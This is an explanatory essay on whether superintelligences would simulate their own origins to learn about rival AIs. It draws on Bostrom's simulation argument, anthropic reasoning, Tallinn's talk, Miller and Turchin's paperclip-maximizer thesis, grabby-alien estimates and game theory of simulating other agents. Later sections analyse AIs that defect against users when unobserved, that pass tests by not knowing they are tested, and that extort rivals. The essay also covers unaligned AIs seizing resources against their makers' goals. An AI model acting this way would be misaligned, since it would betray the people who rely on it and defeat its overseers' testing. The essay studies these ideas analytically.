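# Would superintelligences simulate their own origins to learn about other civilizations' AIs?

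## The simulation argument and the ideas the question needs

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that the world we observe is a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilization. Taking it seriously raises the question of who would simulate people like us, and why.

One answer is that the simulators would be superintelligences, agents far more capable than any human in practically every cognitive task, and that they would want to learn about other superintelligences. Such an agent may expect to meet rivals from other civilizations, or to deal with ones it can never meet, and it cannot observe them in advance. But it could simulate many civilizations and see what kind of AI each produces. The simulations would run up to or through the AI transition, the period in which a civilization creates its first superintelligence and power passes to it or to those who direct it. Several writers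 have proposed something like this, mostly in forum posts and talks, including a talk by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. If they are right, many simulated lives would fall shortly before an AI transition, which is roughly where ours seem to fall.

### Bostrom's argument

The proposal builds on an older piece of reasoning in which rival AIs play no part. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

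1. Almost no civilization at our level reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have most of the technology that physical law and material limits permit.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor simulations, which are simulations of the simulators' own forebears, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

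The derivation is a head count. Write f_P for the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman, f_I for the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations and able to, and N_I for the average number that the interested ones run. For every original history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I simulated ones, and simulated people make up this fraction of everyone with human-type experiences:

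f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

The 1 in the denominator represents the original history. If N_I is enormous, then f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one. These are the three propositions. Some invented numbers show how strongly N_I affects f_sim. Suppose one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those runs ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million. The product is 10, so f_sim is 10/11, or about 91%. With a billion runs each, f_sim is 99.99%, and it would fall below one half only if f_P × f_I were smaller than one in a billion.

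Bostrom's formula assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as a real one. This assumption lets him cancel the average number of people per history, which appears in both the simulated and the original count. It would fail for simulators who ran only the last century before an AI transition, so applying the formula to them requires counting the people in simulated and real histories separately.

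### How many histories a computer could run

Bostrom's case for a very large N_I rests on rough estimates of computing power. He gives two estimates for a single human brain: about 10^14 operations per second, scaled up from the computation needed to replicate a well-understood piece of the retina, and 10^16 to 10^17, based on the number of synapses and their firing rates. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and the operations per second a brain needs, to get 10^33 to 10^36 operations for all human mental history. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform roughly 10^42 operations per second, assuming only mechanisms that engineers already understand. Even at the upper estimate of 10^36 operations per history, one such computer could simulate about a million human histories per second.

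The published range is about ten times too low because of a multiplication error. A hundred billion people living 50 years of 30 million seconds each makes 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life. At 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, that comes to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37 operations. At the top of the corrected range, the computer could run about 70,000 histories per second, rather than a million. (Bostrom's 2001 draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, gives a range ten times lower than the published one.) Bostrom remarks that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much, and he seems right, since a posthuman civilization could build many such computers and run them for longer than a second.

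The assumption that simulating brains takes most of the computation is easier to challenge. Bostrom grants that simulating the universe down to the quantum level is out of reach on known physics, but he thinks a simulation needs only enough detail that nobody inside notices anything wrong. The simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress distant stars, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when someone looks. If someone noticed an error, they could edit the witnesses' memories or rewind a few seconds and try again. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza has argued from the physical resources a full simulation would require that we almost certainly do not live in one. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that this misses the point, because simulators with any given amount of resources could run a vastly larger number of simplified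 worlds than complete ones.

These shortcuts may not work for computers inside the simulation. Their users can check the results, so the simulators may have to track them down to individual logic elements. Bostrom considers the computation this requires negligible for the machines of 2003, but adds in a footnote that machines might eventually take more computation to simulate than nervous systems. He also suggests that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take a prohibitive amount of computation, in which case simulators would end a run as its inhabitants approached that stage. That would be acceptable to a simulator studying ordinary human history, but one who wants to know what kind of AI a civilization produces is most interested in the stage where the heavy computation begins.

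### Two assumptions about minds and evidence

This arithmetic applies to us only if a computer can host experiences like ours. Bostrom assumes substrate-independence, the view that a mind does not require biological neurons and that any system with the right computational structure could have one. He needs only a modest version of this view, that copying the computations of a human brain in fine detail, say at the level of individual synapses, would in fact produce experience. He does not need to assume that a program would be conscious merely because it behaved like a person. He does not argue for the assumption, so a reader who thinks that consciousness depends on biology can reject the argument at this point.

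The other assumption connects the fraction f_sim to what a person should believe. If x per cent of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information about whether experiences like yours are more common inside simulations or outside them, you should be x per cent confident that you live in one. Bostrom calls this a bland indifference principle and compares it to genetics. If x per cent of the population carries a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects, someone who has never had a DNA test should be x per cent confident of carrying it, however much the carriers differ from one another in other ways.

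The "no information" clause can fail if simulators' motives make them more likely to simulate some people than others. Bostrom's FAQ considers simulators who take a special interest in world-historical figures and render everyone else in less detail. A famous person would then have an extra reason to suspect they are in a simulation. The proposal about AI transitions applies the same reasoning to a whole period of history.

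One might also object that the argument undermines itself, because if we live in a simulation, our evidence about computers comes from simulated physics and isn't evidence about the machine running the simulation. Bostrom replies that at least one of his three propositions holds either way. If we live in a simulation, the third is true, and if we don't, the evidence about computing is good and the original reasoning applies. One can therefore accept the argument but reject the simulation hypothesis by favoring one of the other two propositions. In 2003 he recommended dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three. In the FAQ he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number.

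### What the argument leaves open about motive

The simulators' wishes enter the argument only through f_I. The third proposition requires some civilizations to want ancestor simulations, but the reason could be science, entertainment, nostalgia or anything else, and the argument doesn't rank these. Most of what Bostrom wrote about motives in 2003 concerns why civilizations might not run such simulations. Advanced civilizations might all come to regard them as immoral because of the suffering in them, though they would also need a way to enforce a ban. They might also lose interest, since simulation could seem a silly form of recreation to beings who can stimulate their reward centres directly, and its scientific value might be negligible to minds so far beyond ours.

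That last remark is a problem for the proposal, which depends on a superintelligence having something to learn, but it is not decisive. Even a very intelligent agent would not automatically know what arose in a galaxy it has never seen. The question is whether it could work that out with fewer resources than it would need to simulate people living through their history.

The later FAQ comes closer to the proposal. Bostrom gives studying how unsimulated civilizations develop as an example of a motive for simulation, while discussing the philosopher Preston Greene's warning that simulators might shut down a world whose inhabitants found them out. He also explains why he kept to ancestor simulations. The counting is more secure when the simulated people resemble the simulators' ancestors. If simulators create all sorts of people in all sorts of worlds, he sees no obvious way to estimate how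 much those people resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about the simulators' motives, and he is unsure whether indifference still applies across minds that differ so much. The proposal raises these difficulties because its superintelligences would simulate civilizations other than their own.

### Counting observers

The bland principle applies when a person knows what proportion of observers are simulated but not whether she is one of them. Hypotheses about superintelligences' motives raise a harder problem, because they imply different numbers of observers. A universe in which superintelligences run billions of simulated histories contains far more people like us than one in which they run none. Philosophers have two main rules for such cases.

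Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called your reference class. If a hundred prisoners each occupy one of a hundred cells, and ninety of the cells are blue on the outside, each prisoner should be 90% confident that his own is blue. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you increase the weight of each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in your situation would exist if it were true. The two rules agree in the prison example because the number of prisoners is fixed.

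They give different answers in a thought experiment from *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man with a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, and everyone knows the setup. How confident should a man in one of the rooms be that the coin fell tails?

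| Confidence in tails | In the dark | After seeing that his beard is black |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the man in the dark learns nothing from existing, so he gives heads and tails equal probability. When the lights come on and he sees that he has a black beard, he raises the probability of tails to 2/3, because a black beard was certain on tails but had only an even chance on heads. Under SIA, he starts out thinking heads is twice as likely as tails, because heads puts two men in his situation rather than one. Seeing his black beard then brings him back to even odds, because exactly one man has a black beard either way.

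Both rules have awkward consequences. If the reference class is all humans past and future, SSA gives a person who knows she lives early in history a reason to think that few people will come after her. This is the Doomsday argument. SIA cancels this effect, but anyone who follows it should be nearly certain, before any experiment, that a theory of the cosmos is true if it implies vastly more observers in our situation than its rivals do. Bostrom rejects SIA partly for this reason.

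Another difficulty with SSA is that someone must choose the reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a later chapter of the same book, Bostrom counts observer-moments, which are short stretches of one conscious being's experience, instead of whole observers. A man with no lasting memory who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another should be 2/3 confident at any moment that he is in the first. Observer-moments are useful for reasoning about simulations because runs differ in length. A one-month run contains far fewer observer-moments than a century-long run with the same population.

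Bostrom then returns to the bearded men and gives each of them an hour in the dark and an hour in the light. If all their observer-moments belong to one reference class, the man who sees a black beard should again be 2/3 confident of tails. If the moments in the light instead form separate classes according to what each man has learned, his confidence should be 1/2. The coin and the rooms are the same in both cases, so the answers differ only because of the choice of reference class. Bostrom prefers the second treatment, arguing that a man who knows the colour of his beard is in an importantly different state from one who is still wondering.

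### Four separate questions

One possible motive for the simulators is acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate act in ways that benefit each other, each relying on a model of what the other would do. Two superintelligences too far apart to exchange signals might each give some weight to the other's goals because each expects the other to reason the same way.

Whether superintelligences would simulate vast numbers of histories like ours to study AI transitions depends on four questions that are easy to confuse.

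- **Is there a motive?** A superintelligence might want to prepare for rivals, to find partners for acausal trade, or to understand history, and each of these needs its own defence. A reason to want information about other AIs is not yet a reason to get it by simulation.
- **What runs would the motive call for?** Someone who wants a rough idea of which AIs are common can stop much sooner than someone hunting for rare ones. The motive also affects which civilizations are worth running and which part of their history.
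- **Would the runs contain people?** A simulator may be able to predict what a civilization will build from a coarse model in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom discusses "shadow-people", humans simulated only well enough to fool the fully simulated ones, and doubts both that they would be much cheaper and that anything could behave exactly like a person without having experiences.
- **What share of all simulations would they be?** Simulators with other aims would be running simulations too, and the comparison has to count people as well as runs. Bostrom works out that simulations of a single person's life would have to be about 100 billion times as numerous as ancestor simulations before most simulated people lived in them.

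## The proposal and its main versions

### Tallinn's talk

In *Why Now?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Tallinn (2012) began with a puzzle about luck. If computers will soon design better computers, and the process will continue until most of the matter in the universe has become computing machinery, then we live just before the most important event since the Big Bang, and a few programmers may decide how it turns out. Tallinn compared this to winning a lottery. Someone who wins at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at one in 10^60 should suspect that they have misunderstood the rules. He suspected that he had misunderstood the rules of the universe, and that moments like ours are common.

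He presented the talk as a cartoon story about a programmer called Fred, and spent most of it laying out the assumptions his argument needed. The first was that physics is computable, so a computer could in principle reproduce anything that happens, including a person's thinking. The second was that the universe is probably so large and varied that it contains many copies of us. The third was that you should expect your experiences to be of a kind that such a universe produces often, in physical or simulated worlds.

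Tallinn then asked what superintelligences would do once their civilizations' AI transitions were over. He supposed that they would want to find one another and communicate. But light seems very slow to a mind that thinks very fast, most of the multiverse lies where no signal can reach, and travelling to search for others would waste energy. Simulation avoids these problems. If a computer can reproduce the physical process that produced a distant superintelligence, a simulator can run that process and talk to the result. Tallinn suggested that two superintelligences that each interacted with an accurate copy of the other might have something indistinguishable from a conversation.

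The simulator would still need to know whom to simulate. Tallinn proposed searching "mind space" by simulating many physically possible superintelligences, one after another, and picking the most interesting and useful as partners. To avoid computing a shared past twice, the simulator would use a tree search, running one history, rewinding part of it and running it forward again with a change. This produces far more simulated moments shortly before a superintelligence is created than long before, so Fred need not be surprised to find himself close to that event.

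In Tallinn's version, the simulator picks out interesting minds and has no particular need to know how common each kind is. Later versions differ on this point. Talking to a copy tells the original nothing, so the exchange is two-way only if the original runs a matching copy of the simulator. Tallinn did not explain how the two would come to choose each other. He told the audience that the whole idea was just a hypothesis. He also credited several people with the work and guidance behind the talk, including Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark, so parts of the idea may have come from them.

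### Many randomized runs

*Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, changes the motive from conversation to gathering information. Its author, who calls it rushed and very speculative, compares how likely we would be to be involved in creating superintelligence if we live in a simulation and if we don't.

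In an unsimulated world, a soul that woke up in a random one of the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far would have a one in a hundred million chance of being among the first thousand people trying to influence the creation of superintelligence. The author thinks that being one of those people would be much less surprising in a simulation, because the simulator would probably be a powerful AI with reasons to take an interest in them.

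One reason a superintelligence might simulate its own origins is to learn about other AIs, so that it can identify enemies or find partners for acausal trade. The need would be urgent for an AI built on the "Hail Mary" approach, in which programmers who cannot specify good values tell their AI to do what superintelligences elsewhere would want. Since the AI cannot visit the others, it simulates how they might have come into being. Chance affects the outcome, so it runs the process many times with slightly different conditions, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation. To save computation, it repeats the moments that most affect the final AI. The author expects these to include the thoughts of people who got involved early, when they could still change how the AI developed. Researchers who only make AI more capable would be less interesting, since they have less effect on the final AI's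 character.

The result depends heavily on the second probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you start by giving the simulation hypothesis one chance in a thousand. If a tenth of all simulated people are early participants in AI, learning that you are one raises the probability to about 99.99%. If only one in a million is an early participant, the probability rises to about 9%. If simulators mostly run complete copies of their own history, as Bostrom imagined, early participants are as rare inside simulations as outside, and the probability doesn't change. So the argument works only if a large share of simulated people live in transition simulations, which run up to or through an AI transition and show what kind of AI results.

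The author admits that an AI's simulations might mostly put people in other situations, which would undermine the argument. The author also raises three other doubts: our position may not be so unlikely, people in such a simulation might expect to see something different from what we see, and the reasoning about observers may be flawed. The author is most confused about the first, since everyone is exceptional in some way by chance.

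### A simulator that expects rivals

In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin (2025) made the bolder claim that our universe is probably a simulation run by a paperclip maximizer. The name comes from a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, but they use it for any AI that grabs resources for a goal its makers would not share. The AI they describe is expanding through space and expects to meet other superintelligences. It runs the simulation to learn what they will be like, so that it can decide how many resources to devote to military capacity. Superintelligences that can infer each other's values might also avoid destructive wars, and even begin to trade, before they meet.

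Miller and Turchin think that the range of minds evolution produces is far smaller than the range of possible superintelligences. The simulator would therefore start with evolved species and see what they build. Over many runs, it would learn the value distribution, or how often each kind of final goal occurs among the superintelligences that civilizations produce. To save resources for its own goal, it would leave out most cosmic detail, fake most of human history and perhaps make many apparent people non-conscious.

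Tallinn's simulator has to run the other superintelligence to talk to it. Miller and Turchin expect their simulator not to run one, because a simulated superintelligence might do harm in the real universe and because other superintelligences might regard simulating one as a hostile act. Their simulator would instead watch us and infer how our AI would behave. This is safer and takes less computation, but the simulator has to predict a superintelligence's behavior without running it. If it can do that, it may have little need to run the people either.

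According to Miller and Turchin, their thesis basically follows from four premises:

1. We are likely to create a paperclip maximizer.
2. Humans are not too unusual among biological species that develop advanced technology, so such species often create paperclip maximizers.
3. Paperclip maximizers will devote significant resources to inferring what other superintelligences they will meet. They would do so because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to find the same intermediate steps useful.
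4. We are most likely to be in whichever category of simulations contains the most conscious observers similar to us.

According to the fourth premise, we should bet on the largest category, but none of the premises establishes that paperclip maximizers looking for rivals create the largest one. Miller and Turchin argue elsewhere in the post that such an AI could command thousands of galaxies' worth of resources. This suggests it could run a great many simulations, but other simulators might have as many resources.

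They also list observations that their thesis would explain, such as our closeness to an AI transition, the absence of visible aliens, and the suffering in the world, to which a paperclip maximizer would be indifferent. Some of this evidence is weak. For example, they cite the complexity of the world, because the simulator needs an accurate model of the real universe, but also the simplicity of physical law, because simple laws take less computation. They concede that these two points conflict. A more useful prediction is that the simulation will end or reset once humans either lose control to a superintelligence or ensure that they never build one, so a long history after either event would be evidence against their thesis.

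Miller and Turchin give eight reasons why they might be wrong:

- Game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another, so that simulating their origins has no value.
- Efficient simulations might contain no conscious observers.
- Estimating the value distribution directly might take less computation than simulating anyone.
- Intelligent life might be so rare, and the universe expanding in such a way, that the AI would almost certainly never meet a rival.
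- Simulators with other purposes might create huge numbers of observers like us.
- If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many observers like us both inside and outside such simulations, which would make it impossible to say where we probably are.
- We might not be in a simulation.
- We might not be going to create a paperclip maximizer.

Tallinn had also considered the problem of infinity, and answered that people lose lotteries more often than they win them, so frequencies must matter even in an infinite multiverse. This is a fair reason to think some way of comparing infinite populations is correct, but it doesn't establish whether simulated people would outnumber unsimulated people under that method.

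### Why the simulator need not be a paperclip maximizer

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, had already posted a similar thought on Twitter. He guessed that if anyone is simulating him, most of the simulations of him are of this kind, but added that he did not take the idea very seriously. Commenting on Miller and Turchin's post, he said this was because the idea relies on many assumptions and on anthropic reasoning (drawing conclusions from one's own position as an observer), which he generally doesn't trust much. He also thought that a simulation would be most useful if it followed the physics of base reality, the world that is not itself simulated, so he would act much the same whether or not he was in one.

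The remark about how to act suggests that the proposal may not matter, but it is no evidence that the proposal is false. Tallinn took a similar view in his talk. Some of our copies live in base reality, where their actions have real consequences, and even our simulated actions affect what the simulators learn. Miller and Turchin evidently disagree, because they later published *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter that asks the simulator to keep us running and to improve our minds. They appeal to its interests, for instance by arguing that humans might notice blind spots it has missed.

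Miles also objected to the use of a paperclip maximizer. He pointed out that any new superintelligence would want to know about the others it will meet, and that some of those that expand through space will be aligned, meaning that they have the goals their makers intended. He seems right. Miller and Turchin use their first two premises to show that superintelligences with a motive to simulate are common, and aligned ones would support that claim equally well, because an AI that protects its makers has as much reason to learn about dangerous neighbours as one that has killed them.

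In an online discussion titled *How does AI risk affect the simulation hypothesis*, one participant thought that AIs would simulate us mainly because we had taught them well, and that curiosity alone would not justify much computing power. Another replied that even an unaligned AI would simulate the past to estimate how likely different types of AI are.

The simulator's goals could still affect what it runs. An AI whose makers object to creating people who suffer might run fewer histories, or use models in which nobody is conscious. One commenter on *Our Reality* thought that even an aligned AI might run the simulations, faking most of the suffering and fully simulating only the people who influence the creation of AI. That would ease the moral problem, but each run would contain far fewer conscious people.

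### The argument in numbered premises

The three versions differ in detail, but they share an argument that we can reconstruct as follows:

1. Superintelligences arise repeatedly, in separate civilizations.
2. They gain from knowing what other superintelligences value.
3. Simulating the origins of other superintelligences is a good way to learn this.
4. The simulations contain conscious people.
5. Among people who seem to live shortly before an AI transition, those in these simulations outnumber both those whom simulators create for other reasons and those in base reality.
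6. So most people in our apparent position are in such simulations.

Getting from (6) to the conclusion that we are probably in one also requires Bostrom's indifference principle or some other rule for counting observers. The versions make different demands on the premises:

| Premise | Tallinn | *Updating* | Miller and Turchin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Where the others are | Anywhere in the multiverse | Anywhere, for acausal trade | Close enough to meet |
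| 2. What the simulator gains | Partners to talk to | Warning of enemies, or partners for trade | Military planning and early trade |
| 3. What it simulates | Civilizations and their superintelligences | Many randomized origins | Species up to the brink of superintelligence |
| 4. Who is conscious | People in general | At least those who influence the AI | Possibly only some people |
| 5. How common the runs must be | Enough to make our position unsurprising | A large share of simulated experience | More observers like us than in any other category |

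Tallinn's version satisfies the first premise most easily, because a large enough multiverse contains other superintelligences even if they are too rare ever to meet. Miller and Turchin need some to be within reach, as does any version in which the simulator prepares for expansionist aliens. The *Updating* post is less vulnerable on the second premise, because its AI could have either enemies or trading partners in mind, and either motive alone would give it a reason to simulate.

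The third premise requires that simulation be better than the alternatives and that a simulator need many runs. One commenter on the *Updating* post saw no reason to waste effort simulating entire inefficient minds to investigate anything. Tallinn suggested, however, that in a computable universe even a superintelligence might have to run simulations to predict and plan. Tallinn may be right, but a coarse model of a civilization might be enough, just as engineers can predict how an aircraft will fly without simulating its molecules.

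The fourth and fifth premises are connected. Replacing people with non-conscious stand-ins lowers the number of observers in a run, but the simulator could use the computation saved for more runs, so the total number of observers could go up or down. It would go up if the simulator kept the few people who matter most and reran their lives many times, as the *Updating* post describes. But then most people alive today would be stand-ins, and the argument would apply mainly to those who influence the creation of AI.

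Hypothetical figures illustrate Miles's complaint about a pile of assumptions. If each of the first five premises has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 60% each, it is about 8%. Someone who rejects the fifth premise might still believe that we live in a simulation run for some other purpose.

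## Modelling rivals that may be met in space

A superintelligence that spreads through space may eventually reach territory that another one already holds. The idea that it would run simulations to prepare for this predates Miller and Turchin's post. In a LessWrong discussion of Tallinn's talk, one commenter said their own version dated from 2011: superintelligences would simulate their origins to keep expansionist aliens from absorbing their civilization. This is a good reason to simulate only if the simulator would act differently once it knew more about its neighbours.

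The simulator has to decide in advance how many resources to devote to defence, what terms to offer, and how fast to expand. A rival's values affect all of these decisions. The simulator could satisfy a rival that wants a modest amount of something specific, but one that wants to convert all matter will keep fighting for as long as it gains more than it loses. Dispositions matter too, since two rivals with the same goal may differ in whether they keep agreements. Claiming galaxies as fast as possible makes sense if neighbours respect existing borders, but if they seize whatever is weakly held, it may be better to advance more slowly and fortify.

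Distance makes these decisions hard to postpone. Suppose a rival starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the first light from its territory arrives after a billion years and its frontier after two billion, which leaves a billion years of warning. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about ten million years. The light may also show that a rival exists without showing what it wants, and getting an answer to a question across the original distance would take two billion years. The simulator's own outpost 500 million light-years from home cannot wait the billion years needed to request and receive instructions, so it has to carry a policy with it.

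### When better information is worth having

An example with invented numbers shows when knowledge of rivals is valuable. Suppose a superintelligence is certain to meet one rival, and a share p of rivals is aggressive. Full defence uses 5% of its resources and always works. Without defence, it loses 40% of its resources if the rival is aggressive. Its expected loss without defence is 40% × p, so defence is worthwhile when p exceeds 12.5%.

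Studying rivals is therefore worth something only if it could move the estimate of p across that line. If the superintelligence already knows that p is between 20% and 30%, it will defend itself whatever it finds out. But suppose it thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. The average is 17.5%, so without study it defends and loses 5%. If it could learn the true value, it would defend only if p is 30%, losing 5%. If p is 5%, it would leave itself undefended and lose 2% on average. Its expected loss would be 3.5%, so the study is worth the difference, 1.5% of its resources.

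If a meeting is not certain, the expected loss from going undefended has to be multiplied by the chance of one, while the superintelligence pays for defence either way:

| Chance of a meeting | Expected loss without study | Expected loss with study | Value of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 70% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0 |

As the chance of a meeting falls, the value of information about p rises slightly at first, because information helps most when the decision is close. It then falls, reaching zero well before the chance of a meeting does. When that chance is 40%, going undefended is the better choice even if p is 30%, so learning p would not change the decision. A real superintelligence could also choose how much defence to build, instead of all or none. Almost any new information about p would then change the best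 amount, but small corrections would help little, because a slightly wrong amount is nearly as good as the right one.

### How often expanding civilizations would meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of how often such meetings occur. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. A civilization like ours that arose inside one of those regions would notice the changes.

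The model has three parameters. The first comes from the idea that life must pass through several "hard steps", each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is proportional to T^n, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. From the timing of events in Earth's history, Hanson and colleagues estimate the corresponding power for large regions of space, with a middle estimate of 6 and a plausible range of 3 to 12. The second parameter sets how often grabby civilizations arise, and they estimate it by treating today as a typical date for one to begin.

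We can estimate the third parameter, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we see no altered regions in the sky. If grabby civilizations expanded slowly, many would be visible from here. If they expand at close to the speed of light, most of those we could have seen would already have arrived, and we wouldn't exist. *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, a blog post about the model, points out that a search for aliens could therefore succeed only in the very short time between the edge of an expanding region becoming visible and its reaching us. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

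Their main argument for the model is that it explains why we are so early. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, and under the hard-steps formula, advanced life is much more likely to appear on planets with more time. Unless there are very few hard steps and long-lived stars are unsuitable for life, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Grabby civilizations would explain our early date by setting a deadline, since they would take over the universe before later civilizations could appear.

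On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expanded, they would meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 billion years with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, and from about 0.2 to 0.9 billion years with a power of 12 and expansion at three quarters of the speed of light.

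If the model is right, an expanding superintelligence should treat a meeting as almost certain, which puts it near the top row of the table. But the model doesn't help estimate p. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about what happens after a meeting, and mention that it could lead to war or peaceful borders. They find that the earliest civilizations tend to end up with the most territory. This supports a suggestion in *Our Reality* that the simulator would pay extra attention to civilizations that arose early, because their AIs would hold more of the space around it.

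Later work has questioned two of the model's assumptions, one of which is that some hard steps occurred. Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of that basic idea in 2021, but *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) argues from the shared history of life and Earth's surface that the evolution of beings like us was more predictable than the model implies. If so, we may not have appeared surprisingly early, and there is less need for a deadline to explain our timing. That would weaken the evidence for grabby civilizations without showing that they are rare. If intelligence evolves easily, there could be more of them, though it would be harder to explain why we see none.

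The other assumption is that expansion is visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread quietly. An infrared survey found no galaxy obviously dominated by a civilization giving off vast waste heat, but it could not rule out quiet expansion. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes grabby civilizations make are too subtle for us to have noticed, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast they expand. Quiet rivals would strengthen the case for studying rivals in advance, because they might give no warning.

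### If meetings are extremely rare

One of Miller and Turchin's doubts was that their simulator might never meet a rival. This doubt isn't settled just because whole galaxies are at stake and a simulation takes few resources. If the chance of a meeting is one in a million, nobody would devote 5% of their resources to defence even if every rival were aggressive, so knowing p would be worth nothing, however few resources it took to learn.

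The reply works if some precaution takes few enough resources to be worth considering at those odds. If a precaution takes a ten-millionth of the superintelligence's resources and prevents the 40% loss, it is worth taking when p exceeds 25%. If p is again equally likely to be 5% or 30%, learning which is worth one hundred-millionth of the superintelligence's resources. For a superintelligence with 100,000 galaxies averaging 100 million stars each, the average that Hanson and colleagues use, that is about 100,000 stars. On Bostrom's estimates, simulating a great many human histories would take only a tiny fraction of that. If such precautions exist and the simulations reveal p, rarity alone is a weak objection.

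The superintelligence could also wait until it saw a rival before running simulations. Even ten million years of warning would leave ample time to run them, and the superintelligence might never need to. Studying rivals early is useful mainly for decisions it has to make before any rival is visible, such as how fast to expand and what to send with distant outposts.

### Simulating a rival from its code

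The discussion so far has treated the rival as a fixed danger, but a rival may behave differently if it knows that others can predict it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2023, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer analysed games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do.

In their main example, Alice is considering letting a company called Bobble use its AI to manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes everything, so Alice loses $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Knowing this, she keeps her money. Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to test it at a cost of $7,000. The AI cannot tell whether it is in a test.

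A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The original outcome, in which Alice stays away, is still an equilibrium, but there is now another in which Bobble defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 by never simulating, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. In the new equilibrium, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both are better off than if she had stayed away.

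In this equilibrium, Alice simulates 5/6 of the time at any cost between zero and $20,000, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cheaper simulation therefore doesn't lead her to simulate more, but it does lead Bobble to defect less. Bobble's probability of defecting is one percentage point for every $1,000 of the cost, which makes Alice's expected gain from the information equal to its cost. Above $20,000, she never simulates.

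Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes a better outcome possible for both players, provided it takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can do harm. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also ruin a partnership that depends on privacy, for instance if one partner could use it to learn the other's password and steal their joint profits.

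Chicken is the example most like a dispute over territory. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver is sure to simulate the other, the simulated driver can commit to going straight, knowing that the simulator will find out and swerve. A superintelligence that simulated its neighbour might likewise find that the neighbour had built itself to attack unless it received more territory. This result depends on the paper's assumption that a simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns. A simulator that could commit to standing firm would be harder to exploit.

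### Sampling possible rivals

The benefits in these games come from simulating the agent you will actually face. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes two benefits for a simulator that can test an agent repeatedly. Testing screens out bad agents, because if an agent sometimes misbehaves, its chance of escaping notice falls exponentially with the number of tests. It also discourages misbehaviour, because an agent that cannot tell a test from reality has a reason to behave well in both. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), two agents watch simulations of their own interaction, which may contain further simulations. Each agent is far more likely to be simulated than real and gains from defecting only if it is real, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. The set-up also allows one agent to extort the other, for example by insisting on the right to defect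 in some rounds.

A superintelligence that has never met its rival doesn't have the rival's code. It can only simulate civilizations that might exist and count how many build each kind of AI. Alice would be in a similar position if she could survey AI companies in general but could not inspect Bobble's. With her payoffs, she should trust an unfamiliar company if fewer than 20% of companies cheat. The survey is worth doing only if it could move her estimate across that threshold, as in the defence example. She still wouldn't know whether Bobble cheats, and the survey would do little to deter Bobble from cheating.

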